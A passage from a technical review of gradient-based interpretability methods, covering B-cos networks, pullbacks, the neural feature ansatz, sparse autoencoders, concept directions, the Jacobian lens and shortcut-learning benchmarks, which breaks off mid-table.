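Stronger pressure also made the models rely more on the word "black" as a shortcut for detecting toxicity. Of the test texts containing the word, 49 per cent were labelled toxic. The ordinary model classified 53 per cent of them as toxic, and the B-cos models classified 60 per cent as toxic with B = 1, 57 per cent with B = 1.5 and 74 per cent with B = 2.5. In one harmless text that the model with B = 2.5 misclassified, replacing "blacks" with "whites" cut its confidence from 99.7 to 6.8 per cent. The map attributed most of the score to that word, so a reader could have spotted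 the shortcut, although the conversion had increased the model's reliance on it.

### Reading alignment from ordinary networks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, argue that ordinary pretrained networks already contain meaningful alignment, but that the usual gradient obscures it. They use W(x) for a standard network and call the row for a chosen output that output's pullback. In a ReLU network the pullback is the gradient, so freezing changes nothing. They attribute the noise in gradient maps to each unit's hard on-off switching, which drops part of a feature entirely if it falls just below the threshold.

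Their remedy changes only the backward pass. They replace each ReLU's slope of 0 or 1 with Φ(z/τ), where z is the unit's input, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is 0.6. This is roughly the ReLU's average slope over small random changes to z. They similarly soften max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a window.

In Shrikumar and colleagues' two-input network, z is −1 and the gradient is (0, 0) at x = (−1, −1). The softened gate is Φ(−1.67) = 0.048, so the map becomes (0.010, 0.019). This shows that raising either input would help switch the unit on and that the second input matters twice as much as the first. But the values are tiny compared with the true effect of switching the unit on, and the softened map no longer reproduces the network's output.

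A variant called PullbackAscent moves the image a few steps along the softened pullback, recomputing the pullback at each step, and uses the total change as the explanation. With ten steps towards "ostrich", recognisable necks and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostrich. The same procedure with ordinary gradients mostly produced noise.

Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with pullbacks in four explanation methods and tested them on three pretrained networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Results clearly improved in 46 of 60 comparisons, clearly worsened in seven and showed no clear change in the other seven. In ResNet-50, the single-step map's infidelity, which measures its error in predicting the effect of perturbing the image, fell from 83.3 to 6.0. The share of attribution on the correct parts of a mosaic of photographs rose from 0.63 to 0.75. The transformer's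 results improved in 13 of 20 comparisons. Satkiewicz and colleagues didn't soften the transformer's gates, which are already smooth, so its results measure the effect of freezing attention and normalisation instead.

These scores are weaker evidence for alignment than they first appear. The experiments score explanations but don't report the angle between W(x) and x, and they include no B-cos network for comparison. None of the six measures tests whether the maps change when the weights are randomized. Guided Backprop, which also alters ReLU slopes, failed that test on ordinary photographs. One measure is the similarity between maps for different classes, where lower is better. On ResNet-50, PullbackAscent scored 0.212 and the gradient version scored 0.002. Satkiewicz and colleagues attribute this to visual features that classes share, which is plausible, but a map that mostly traced the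 image would also score badly.

### Retraining or a new readout

Wang and colleagues' ablations are the best existing test because they include readouts of W(x)x from an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. BERT's activation functions are smooth, so Satkiewicz and colleagues' rules would not soften them, and the pullback would be essentially the same readout. The results below are for hate speech. The pointing test joins texts of different classes and measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct text.

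| Network | Readout | Masking score | Pointing test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | Gradient times input | 19.16 | 47.24 |
| Ordinary BERT | W(x)x | 44.92 | 70.20 |
| Converted, B = 1 | W(x)x | 57.19 | 70.18 |
| Converted, B = 1.5 | W(x)x | 59.66 | 77.57 |
| Converted, B = 1.5, ordinary cross-entropy | W(x)x | 49.22 | 79.21 |
| Converted, B = 1.5 | Gradient times input | 44.93 | 53.57 |

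Changing only the readout produced most of the total gain on both measures, which supports Satkiewicz and colleagues. Retraining added a further gain, but its source differed between the measures. On the masking score, nearly all of it was present at B = 1, where there is no alignment pressure, so it came from the other changes, such as removing the biases and switching the loss. On the pointing test, all of it came from raising B. The last row shows that the readout still matters after conversion, because the gradient of a B-cos network remains a poor guide to token importance.

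On images, by contrast, Böhle and colleagues found that W(x)x located objects clearly less well in an ordinary ReLU network, where it equals gradient times input, than in B-cos networks. But that readout was unsoftened, and nobody has yet compared a softened pullback on an ordinary network with W(x)x on the same network converted to B-cos. A decisive experiment would start both networks from the same pretrained weights and fine-tune them on the same data for the same time, with the same loss and no biases, so that only B differed. It would then apply all three readouts (gradient, frozen and softened) to both networks and to copies with random weights. It would test how well each map predicts the measured effect of replacing particular regions, relative to random maps for the same network, to avoid favoring networks that are easy to disrupt. It would also report the cosine between each row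 of W(x) and the input, which is the alignment in dispute.

If the softened map of the ordinary network predicted those effects as well as the converted network's own map, retraining would be unnecessary for explanation. If the converted network's map predicted them better, that would justify the accuracy lost to alignment pressure. Conversion still wouldn't help explain a decision that an existing model has already made, because the converted BERT gives different answers to some texts and its maps explain only its own answers.

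## Using gradients to shape and read internal features

In B-cos networks, alignment comes from the design of the units. In networks with ordinary units, researchers use gradients to shape internal features or to read them, but not always the gradient with respect to the input. Shrikumar and colleagues' two-input network, with z = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2, h = ReLU(z) and S = 0.1 + 0.2h, has the input gradient (0.2, 0.4) at (1, 1). By the chain rule, this is the product of two other derivatives:

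∂S/∂x = ∂S/∂h × ∂h/∂x = 0.2 × (1, 2).

The activation gradient ∂S/∂h measures how the output S responds to a change in an internal value h. The input gradient of a hidden unit, ∂h/∂x, measures how that internal value responds to the input x. A method that shapes only one of them doesn't control the other, so it doesn't control the network's input gradient, which depends on both.

### Weights and average sensitivity

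Even without a gradient penalty, ordinary training tends to give large weights to the inputs that most affect the output. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, express this as a relation between two matrices that have one row and one column per input. One is WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. Its diagonal entries are the sums of the squared weights leaving each input. The other is the average gradient outer product,

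A = (1/n) Σₚ ∇f(xₚ) ∇f(xₚ)ᵀ.

The entry of the matrix A in row i and column j is the product of the gradient's entries i and j, averaged over n training examples, so the diagonal holds the average squared sensitivity to each input. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that, after training, WᵀW is proportional to A, where W is the layer's weight matrix. For the first layer, A uses input gradients; for later layers, it uses gradients with respect to the activations entering that layer.

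Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. In four tasks on photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation ranged from 0.970 to 0.998.

Because A averages over the whole dataset, its diagonal can serve as a single saliency map for the network. For a network trained to detect lipstick, this map highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66 per cent, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 per cent, so the network was indeed using the eyes as a shortcut. The ansatz suggests that networks learn such shortcuts because a simple cue that predicts the label has a large effect on the output, and training then gives that cue even more weight.

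*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves the relation for linear networks, with a different exponent. If the layers start out balanced, which roughly means equally strong, WᵀW in the first of L layers equals A to the power 1/L. For example, if both layers of a two-layer network multiply by 3, the output is 9x, A is 81 and WᵀW is 9, the square root of 81. If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay balances them.

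Tansley and colleagues also show that the relation can fail in a ReLU network that fits its data perfectly. Take f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. The weight matrix is the identity, so WᵀW has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The gradient is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), each a quarter of the time, which gives

A = [0.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.5].

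No positive power of A is proportional to the identity. But the Pearson correlation between the entries of A and WᵀW is exactly 1, because each entry of A is one quarter of the matching entry of WᵀW, plus one quarter, and Pearson correlation ignores a constant added to every entry. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used Pearson correlation, so their high values are weaker evidence of proportionality than they appear.

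Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with an exact relation. Let h be the vector that enters a layer, ℓ the loss on one example and λ the strength of weight decay. When training has converged, the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero. Multiplying that equation by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σₚ (∂ℓₚ/∂hₚ) hₚᵀ.

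The diagonal of the right-hand side is, up to sign and the factor 1/λ, the familiar gradient times input for the loss, averaged over the training set. The weights leaving a value are therefore large exactly when shrinking that value would, to first order, raise the average loss.

To separate the two relations, one experiment used a network trained on y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, where nearly every input was (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient at that input is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so A reflects almost only the first two inputs. The network still needs large weights on the other two to handle the rare inputs where x₃x₄ matters. The cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068 for A and 0.994 for the exact relation. Averaging gradients over a dataset can thus miss a rule that rarely applies but accounts for most of the weights. But the exact relation matches the weights poorly for most of training and becomes accurate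 only near the end.

### Activations, gradients and weights within a layer

The canonical representation hypothesis extends these relations to the activations themselves. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) consider any layer that turns an activation vector h_a into h_b = Wh_a. They write g for the negative gradient of the loss with respect to an activation, so these are activation gradients. On each side of the layer they define three matrices:

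H = E[hhᵀ], G = E[ggᵀ], and Z = WᵀW on the input side or WWᵀ on the output side,

where E is the average over the training set. H describes the directions in which activations are large, and G the directions in which the loss is sensitive. The hypothesis is that H, G and Z become proportional to one another on each side, which makes six pairwise relations.

Their explanation is a balance between noise and weight decay. Once H_b has stopped changing on average,

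0 = c(E[g_b h_bᵀ] + E[h_b g_bᵀ]) − 2γH_b + ηc²G_b,

where η is the learning rate, γ the strength of weight decay and c the average squared length of h_a. The bracketed terms come from learning, the next term is the shrinkage from weight decay, and the last is the growth caused by noisy training steps. Along a direction that doesn't affect the loss, g is zero, so only the shrinkage remains and the activations must fade to zero. If all six relations hold, a direction has activations exactly when it affects the loss. This would justify a common practice in interpretability, which is to study the directions in which activations vary most and assume that they matter to the model.

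Ziyin and colleagues measured alignment by Pearson correlation, after subtracting means and scaling each vector to length one. In the last layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, all six relations had correlations above 0.7 early in training and higher ones later. In image networks trained without labels, H and G aligned well in fully connected layers but less well in convolutional ones. In a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, the alignment of H and G within each attention head was stronger than that between different heads or between a head's initial and final activations.

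In that transformer, the two matrices were related by a power law instead of being proportional. The exponent was 3 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 after that. So if the loss gradients had twice the variance along one main direction as along another, the activations had eight times the variance in the first layer, four times in the second and twice in the rest. Ziyin and colleagues prove that such power laws follow when only one relation on each side of the layer holds.

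They give several reasons why the full set of relations fails to hold. The proof requires the weights to be at a minimum and their products WWᵀ and WᵀW to stay constant on average. Noisy training on small batches rarely meets both conditions at once, particularly in early layers. With weak weight decay, some relations take longer to form than any practical training run lasts. The proof also assumes that a vector's length doesn't depend on its direction, but one of their experiments contradicts this.

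The hypothesis also shows a weakness in the neural feature ansatz, which uses gradients of the output. If a developer changes the units of one output from metres to centimetres and adjusts the loss to match, the task stays the same, but that output's gradient becomes 100 times larger, which changes A. The gradients of the loss don't change. In Boix-Adsera and colleagues' tests on digits and small photographs, however, the exact relation generally matched the trained weights better than either kind of gradient matrix.

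All these relations are averages over a dataset. They don't make a layer's weights resemble any particular input, which B-cos training is meant to do, or make a single unit easier to describe.

### Making hidden units depend on different inputs

*TANGOS* (Jeffares, Liu et al., 2023) trains the input gradients of hidden units directly. It is designed for tabular data, where every unit in a fully connected network can depend on every column. For hidden unit i, let aⁱ = ∂hᵢ/∂x. The method adds two penalties to the prediction loss. The specialisation penalty is the average L1 norm of aⁱ, which pushes each unit to depend on few inputs. The orthogonalisation penalty is the average absolute cosine similarity between aⁱ and aʲ over all pairs of units, which pushes different units to have different gradients. An example with two units and two inputs shows why both penalties are necessary.

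| Gradients of the two units | Specialisation | Orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The units in the top row are sparse but redundant. The two units in the middle row have perpendicular gradients, but each uses both inputs. Only the bottom row, where each unit uses a different input, scores low on both penalties.

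The specialisation penalty can be reduced without making units more specialised. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the unit's input gradient ten times smaller. Weight decay discourages this because it penalises the larger outgoing weight. Jeffares and colleagues recommend combining their method with other regularisers.

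One experiment compared TANGOS with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, on a dataset of temperature forecasts from 25 South Korean weather stations. Weight decay and dropout both made the units' gradients more alike, while TANGOS made them less alike and gave the best predictions on new data.

They explain this by treating the units in the last hidden layer as an ensemble whose weighted sum is the prediction. If the weights sum to one, the squared error of the ensemble equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance between each member's prediction and the ensemble's. Suppose two equally weighted units predict 4 and 8 and the correct value is 5. The ensemble predicts 6, so its squared error is 1. The members' squared errors average (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and their diversity is 4, and 5 − 4 = 1. Making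 the units respond to different inputs should raise diversity, which lowers the error as long as the individual units don't get much worse.

This evidence concerns prediction more than interpretability. A unit that depends on three measurements should be easier to describe than one that depends on thirty, but its response to those three could still be complicated. The penalties act only on ∂h/∂x, so they don't control how much the output relies on each unit.

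### Sparse autoencoders and their gradient variant

In a language model, a single entry of an activation vector seldom stands for one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few meaningful directions. Given an activation h, it computes

y = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c) and ĥ = W_dec y + b.

The vector y has many more entries than h. Training keeps most of them at zero and makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible, without changing the language model. Each entry of y is called a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. One method, TopK, enforces sparsity by keeping only the k largest latents. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a latent and try to name its concept.

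The usual training counts only the size of the reconstruction error. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that changes of the same size in a model's activations could differ in their effect on its loss by a factor of up to 1,000, depending on their direction. A standard autoencoder may therefore neglect a small activation that has a large effect. Their gradient sparse autoencoder still minimises reconstruction error but chooses the k latents by the score

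zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ · ∇L|),

where zᵢ is the latent's value before selection, dᵢ its direction and ∇L the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation. The gradient part is an attribution-patching estimate of the effect of removing the latent.

Suppose k is 1, β is 100, and two latents have values 5 and 2, with |dᵢ · ∇L| equal to 0.01 and 0.1. TopK keeps the latent with value 5. The gradient scores are 5 × 2 = 10 and 2 × 11 = 22, so the gradient version keeps the latent with value 2. ∇L depends on the actual next token in the text, so this choice uses information that isn't in the activation.

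On the seventh layer of GPT-2, the gradient version reconstructed activations about as well as TopK, and replacing the activations with its reconstructions raised the model's loss slightly less. When k was 32, 34 per cent of the gradient version's latents were dead (inactive for five batches in a row), compared with 43 per cent for TopK.

The larger difference was in steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activation to change the output. Olmo and colleagues used the unembedding to find the tokens each direction points towards, then measured how much steering raised those tokens' probability. The average increase was more than five times as large as with TopK, and other tokens gained less. The strongest latents were about equally strong in both versions, so most of the gain came from having fewer latents with no effect. The test favours latents that point directly at output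 tokens, so a latent that affects the output only through later computation could score badly.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

An autoencoder finds its directions first, and a person names them afterwards. When researchers already know which concept they want, they can construct a direction for it from contrasting examples. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, tested which information is best for this. One of their contrasts pairs "she" with "he" in the same sentence. They recorded three things for each version:

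- the activation values once the pronoun is in the text;
- the activation gradient of the loss for predicting that pronoun, at the position just before it;
- the gradient of the same loss with respect to the model's parameters.

None of these is an input gradient. They built a direction from each in two ways, by averaging the differences between the paired versions and by training a small encoder and decoder with a single internal number. They tested all six combinations on 15 tasks, from gender and emotion to grammatical person, in ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

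The detection score was the worst result among several measures of how well a direction separates the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts. The intervention test measured the change in the target token's probability when the activations or parameters were moved along the direction. The model's general language-modelling score had to stay within 1 per cent of normal, to rule out changes that simply damaged the model.

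Averaged activation values were best for detecting concepts, while averaged parameter gradients changed behaviour most effectively. Averaged activation gradients had about twice the effect of averaged activation values, even though both methods add a vector to the same activations. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers didn't select the best layer. Directions from existing sparse autoencoders had the weakest effects.

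A direction that makes a concept easy to detect can have little effect on the output. Suppose a two-number activation is (5, 1) when a concept is present and (−5, −1) when it is absent, and later layers use only the second number, which equals the target logit. The difference between the activations is (10, 2), mostly along the first number, so the concept is easy to detect there. But moving the activation one unit in the direction of this difference raises the logit by only 0.20, while moving it one unit along the activation gradient, (0, 1), raises the logit by 1.

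The setup also favours gradients. The "she" and "he" versions have identical activations until the pronoun appears, so comparing activations can only reveal a difference from that point on, but an intervention has to act before it. To test how much this matters, Drechsel and Herbold selected autoencoder latents from the earlier position. The average effect rose from 0.050 to 0.075 but stayed far below that of the gradient methods, so timing explains only part of the gap. Gradients also have an advantage because the test measures the target token's probability, and the gradient is by definition the direction that changes that token's loss fastest. The experiments don't cover effects on longer passages of text.

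### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses derivatives to read a language model's activations without retraining it or choosing a concept in advance. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026). The method builds on the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. The resulting ranked list of tokens is often meaningless in early layers, because a concept may lie along a different direction there than in the final layer.

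The Jacobian lens estimates how directions change between a layer and the end of the model. If h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, the lens matrix is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t],

averaged over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. The readout is softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)), where W_U is the unembedding. These are derivatives of one internal state with respect to another, so the lens doesn't show which input words mattered. Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens.

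Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the unembedding maps the first to "ant" and the second to "spider". If the later layers swap the entries, an activation of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The logit lens decodes the original activation as "ant", while the Jacobian lens decodes it as "spider" because its matrix includes the swap.

Golden's detached Jacobian is exact but valid only for the prompt it was computed on, whereas the lens uses the same approximate matrix for every prompt. The lens averages over contexts to remove effects specific to one context and keep the model's general tendency to output a word, but averaging can also remove real effects. If an activation raises a logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is zero and the lens misses the effect.

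### Evidence from swapping concepts

The main evidence comes from interventions. Each token has a lens vector, its row of W_U J_ℓ. To exchange two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues find how much of each lens vector the activation contains, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

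The "spider" vector might simply contain some of the direction for "8". To check this, they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

They also tested whether lens vectors matter more than other directions that encode the same concept. They built a direction for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens, then split each direction into a sum of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder.

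| Swapped component, 90 prompts | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two concepts | 60% |
| Part made of lens vectors (about 10 to 15% of the variance) | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens vectors held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the effect therefore passes through a small part of the representation. Lens vectors account for at most 10 per cent of the total variance in the model's activations, so the lens misses most of the internal state.

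A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whatever the question was. Swapping it with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But after the same swap, the model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. A readout therefore shows what information is available, but testing whether the model used it requires an intervention.

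Removing the ten strongest lens vectors at each position across a broad band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, perhaps because the written text contained the intermediate results.

Gurnee and colleagues also used this account to shape a model. They trained it to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, without directly training its behaviour in the uninterrupted task. Its behaviour there improved, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement, which links the change in behaviour to the model's internal features.

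### Doubts about the lens

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and that its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the same two limits but describes the lens as more useful for interventions than its predecessors.

Anthropic also invited an outside researcher to review the work publicly. The reviewer found strong evidence that models store intermediate results for later layers to use, and considered the lens a useful but noisy approximation of that store. The reviewer thought the lens was better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and that its errors matter more in interventions than in readouts. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens averaged over only 25 prompts.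 On some of their prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the timing argument is weaker for that model.

An independent attempt to use the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. It ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Next-token prediction is a poor test of a tool for finding unspoken concepts, but the Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, where its averaging over later positions should help. Fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its typical rank in early layers about twentyfold, but not enough to match the logit lens.

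The logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, and the test didn't include two-step questions or concept swaps, so the failure doesn't contradict the results on Claude models. It does show that the correction for changing directions can make readouts worse in a small model.

Later variants change what the lens averages or differentiates. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which looks for hidden backdoors in fine-tuned models, sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately in each. This could preserve opposite effects that would cancel in a single average, if they fall into different clusters. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to models that run the same layers several times. Differentiating the state after the last loop gave unusable readouts in both looped models, but differentiating states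 that the earlier activations could influence gave lenses whose token directions changed the models' answers as predicted.

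## Testing whether training changed the model or only its saliency map

Faruqui and Dubey's chest X-ray networks learned to produce maps that fitted radiologists' boxes much better, but the steady F1 scores left open whether the networks also diagnosed patients differently. A developer who has trained a pneumonia detector to ignore a hospital's tag can make four measurements to find out:

- accuracy on X-rays where the tag no longer predicts pneumonia;
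- accuracy on images that show only the lungs, compared with accuracy on images that show only the tag;
- plausibility, here the share of attribution that falls on the lungs;
- faithfulness, for example in a deletion test.

The two accuracy tests measure the model's behaviour and don't involve a saliency map. Plausibility depends only on the map and the annotation. Only faithfulness compares the map with the model's behaviour.

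### A benchmark with planted shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel made all four measurements on the same networks. They built each image by pasting a randomly resized and rotated item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto a CIFAR-10 photograph. The network has to identify which of ten classes the item belongs to. Because software assembled the images, the annotation mask follows the clothing exactly.

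Each version of the dataset contains one of three planted shortcuts. The first is a coloured square in the top left corner, which imitates the markers found in some medical images. The second is a background photograph whose category correlates with the class of clothing. The third is a colour tint over the whole image, similar to the way images from different hospitals or scanners can differ. The shortcut matches the correct class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 in the training images. One test set of 5,000 images keeps the same correlation, and another assigns the shortcut at random, so that it matches the class a tenth of the time.

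They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They added one of four objectives to the usual loss. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) had combined all four to train networks that answer questions about pictures.

| Objective | Term added to the loss |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Prediction loss on a copy that shows only the clothing, on a uniform background |
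| Uncertainty | Distance from equal probabilities for all classes when a disc covers the clothing |
| Invariance | Share of the gradient map that falls outside the clothing |
| Alignment | One minus the cosine similarity between the gradient map and the mask |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the network's inputs during training. Invariance and Alignment act on its input gradient, like the right-for-the-right-reasons loss. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five strengths for each objective, with five random seeds per strength. They then chose the strength with the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test set and used the networks trained at that strength for every other measurement.

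### Behaviour and maps improved under different objectives

The untreated networks learned the shortcuts. As the correlation increased, their accuracy rose on the test set that kept it and fell on the one that didn't, most steeply for the square and the tint. The table summarises how each objective changed ResNet-18.

| Objective | Accuracy with random shortcuts | Reliance on the clothing | Attribution on the clothing | Faithfulness |
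|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Up by as much as 4.8 points on average | Clearest increase | Modest increase | Often lower |
| Uncertainty | Rarely higher | Inconsistent | No consistent change | No clear pattern |
| Invariance and Alignment | Up by 1.6 points on average at most | Small, inconsistent increases | Up by as much as 14 points on average | Higher in some settings, mainly for gradient maps |

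Sufficiency worked best against the square and against strongly correlated backgrounds, because showing only the clothing removes both. It worked less well against the tint, which also colours the clothing. No objective noticeably improved accuracy on images without a shortcut, so the gains probably came from weakening the shortcut rather than from a general benefit of extra training terms. As expected, accuracy often fell on the test set that kept the correlation, because using the shortcut raises accuracy there.

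Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance by subtracting accuracy on shortcut-only images from accuracy on clothing-only images. A network that scores 60 per cent on clothing alone and 90 per cent on the square alone would get −30. The untreated ResNet-18 relied more on the square than on the clothing even when the two agreed only half the time. Sufficiency shifted its reliance towards the clothing. Uncertainty sometimes reduced accuracy on the square alone, but it often reduced accuracy on the clothing alone too, so it was not a clear improvement.

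The vision transformer started from higher accuracy and had less room to improve, but the objectives compared in much the same way. Combining all four objectives didn't combine their benefits. It helped in some settings with the square, but it often lowered accuracy considerably where the shortcut still held. Dembinsky and colleagues reused the strengths they had chosen for each objective separately, so tuning them jointly might give better results.

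The 14-point gain in attribution mostly confirms that training reached its target. Plausibility here is the fraction of absolute attribution inside the mask, and Invariance minimises the fraction outside it, so for the plain gradient the metric and the training objective measure nearly the same thing. Dembinsky and colleagues also drew maps with five other methods. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which average gradients, improved in a similar pattern. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and record the output, improved less and less consistently. If the networks had largely stopped responding to the background, these three methods should have shown this too.

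### Why the measurements can disagree

A gradient map can become more plausible without the network becoming less sensitive to the shortcut, because both gradient objectives depend only on relative sizes. Suppose the absolute gradients add up to 6 on the clothing and 4 elsewhere, which puts 60 per cent of the attribution on the clothing. If training raises the 6 to 16, the share rises to 80 per cent, though the network's response to everything else is unchanged. The gradient can also miss the effect of a large change, such as turning a red square blue. More generally, a network's maps can change a great deal with little effect on its behaviour.

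Dembinsky and colleagues interpret their results through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Agreement with a mask may be a useful sign of good reasoning, but it is weaker evidence when the network was trained to agree with masks.

The drop in faithfulness under Sufficiency looks stranger, because behaviour improved. It depends partly on how the score works. The Decaying Degradation Score removes pixels in n steps and is

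DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³.

Mᵢ is 1 if the network still makes its original prediction after i steps of removing the highest-scoring pixels, and 0 if it doesn't. Lᵢ is defined the same way, but for removing the lowest-scoring pixels first. The cubed factor gives early steps most of the weight. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02.

The score can be lower for a network that behaves better. Suppose one network relies on the coloured square, and its map ranks the square first. Removing the top quarter of the pixels destroys the prediction at once, while removing the lowest-ranked pixels first leaves it intact until the last step. The score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55. A second, better-behaved network recognises a coat by its collar, sleeves and outline. Its map correctly highlights the coat, but the prediction holds after the first step because the remaining cues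 are enough. If the prediction fails at the second step when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, and at the third when the lowest-ranked are removed first, the score is only 0.42.

This may explain some of the measured drop, but Dembinsky and colleagues offer another reason. When the square's correlation was 0.95, the combined objective raised accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but lowered the explanation methods' faithfulness scores. The original maps had been faithful because they highlighted the square. The researchers suggest that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network, which still responded somewhat to the square.

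Sufficiency may also affect the test directly, because it trains the network on images whose background has the mean colour, and the main version of the test replaces removed pixels with that same colour. A network trained on such images should keep its prediction longer as pixels are removed, even when the map ranks background pixels highly. Adding random noise to the pixels instead led to similar conclusions, so this can't be the whole explanation. With the background shortcut at 0.95, Sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance while the score fell for all six explanation methods.

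### Limits of the benchmark

Choosing each strength by its accuracy on the test set, then reporting that same accuracy, makes the gains look larger than they are. If none of five strengths had any effect and chance moved each result by about one point (one standard deviation), the best of the five would still look about 1.2 points better on average. Averaging over many datasets wouldn't remove this bias, because each dataset contributes its own best result. A gain of 1.6 points could therefore be partly noise, but a gain of 4.8 points is harder to explain that way.

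The choice also assumes that the developer has images in which the shortcut is random. A developer with enough of these images could simply train on them. Dembinsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with strengths chosen for reliance, plausibility or faithfulness. The objective that looked most successful varied with the criterion, though Invariance and Alignment remained the best for plausibility.

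The images are also simpler than real ones. The masks are perfect, and in two of the three cases the shortcut lies outside the object. The experimenters knew which shortcut they had planted, while the developers in Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues' study had to look for one they didn't suspect. Dembinsky and colleagues used only the plain gradient as a training signal, so their results may not hold for objectives based on integrated gradients or on inner layers.

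### X-rays where accuracy improved and maps did not

Similar disagreements had already appeared in work on medical images. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began by assuming that networks that generalise well have saliency maps that highlight the right anatomy. On small synthetic images of crosses with a misleading box in the corner, networks with better maps did make better predictions.

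They then built two tasks from real chest X-rays. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90 per cent of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two image collections. In the second, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90 per cent of the sick patients had X-rays taken from the same direction, front or back. The test sets reversed these correlations. The heart task used a circular mask that excluded the edges of the image, and the pneumonia task used radiologists' boxes as masks.

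Of the methods they compared, GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two logits and penalises it outside the mask. ActDiff scrambles the pixels outside the mask and penalises the distance between the network's internal features for the original and scrambled images. A control trains only on scrambled images. The AUC in the table is the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. Overlap compares the highest-scoring pixels of the gradient map with the mask and is 1 for a perfect match.

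| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
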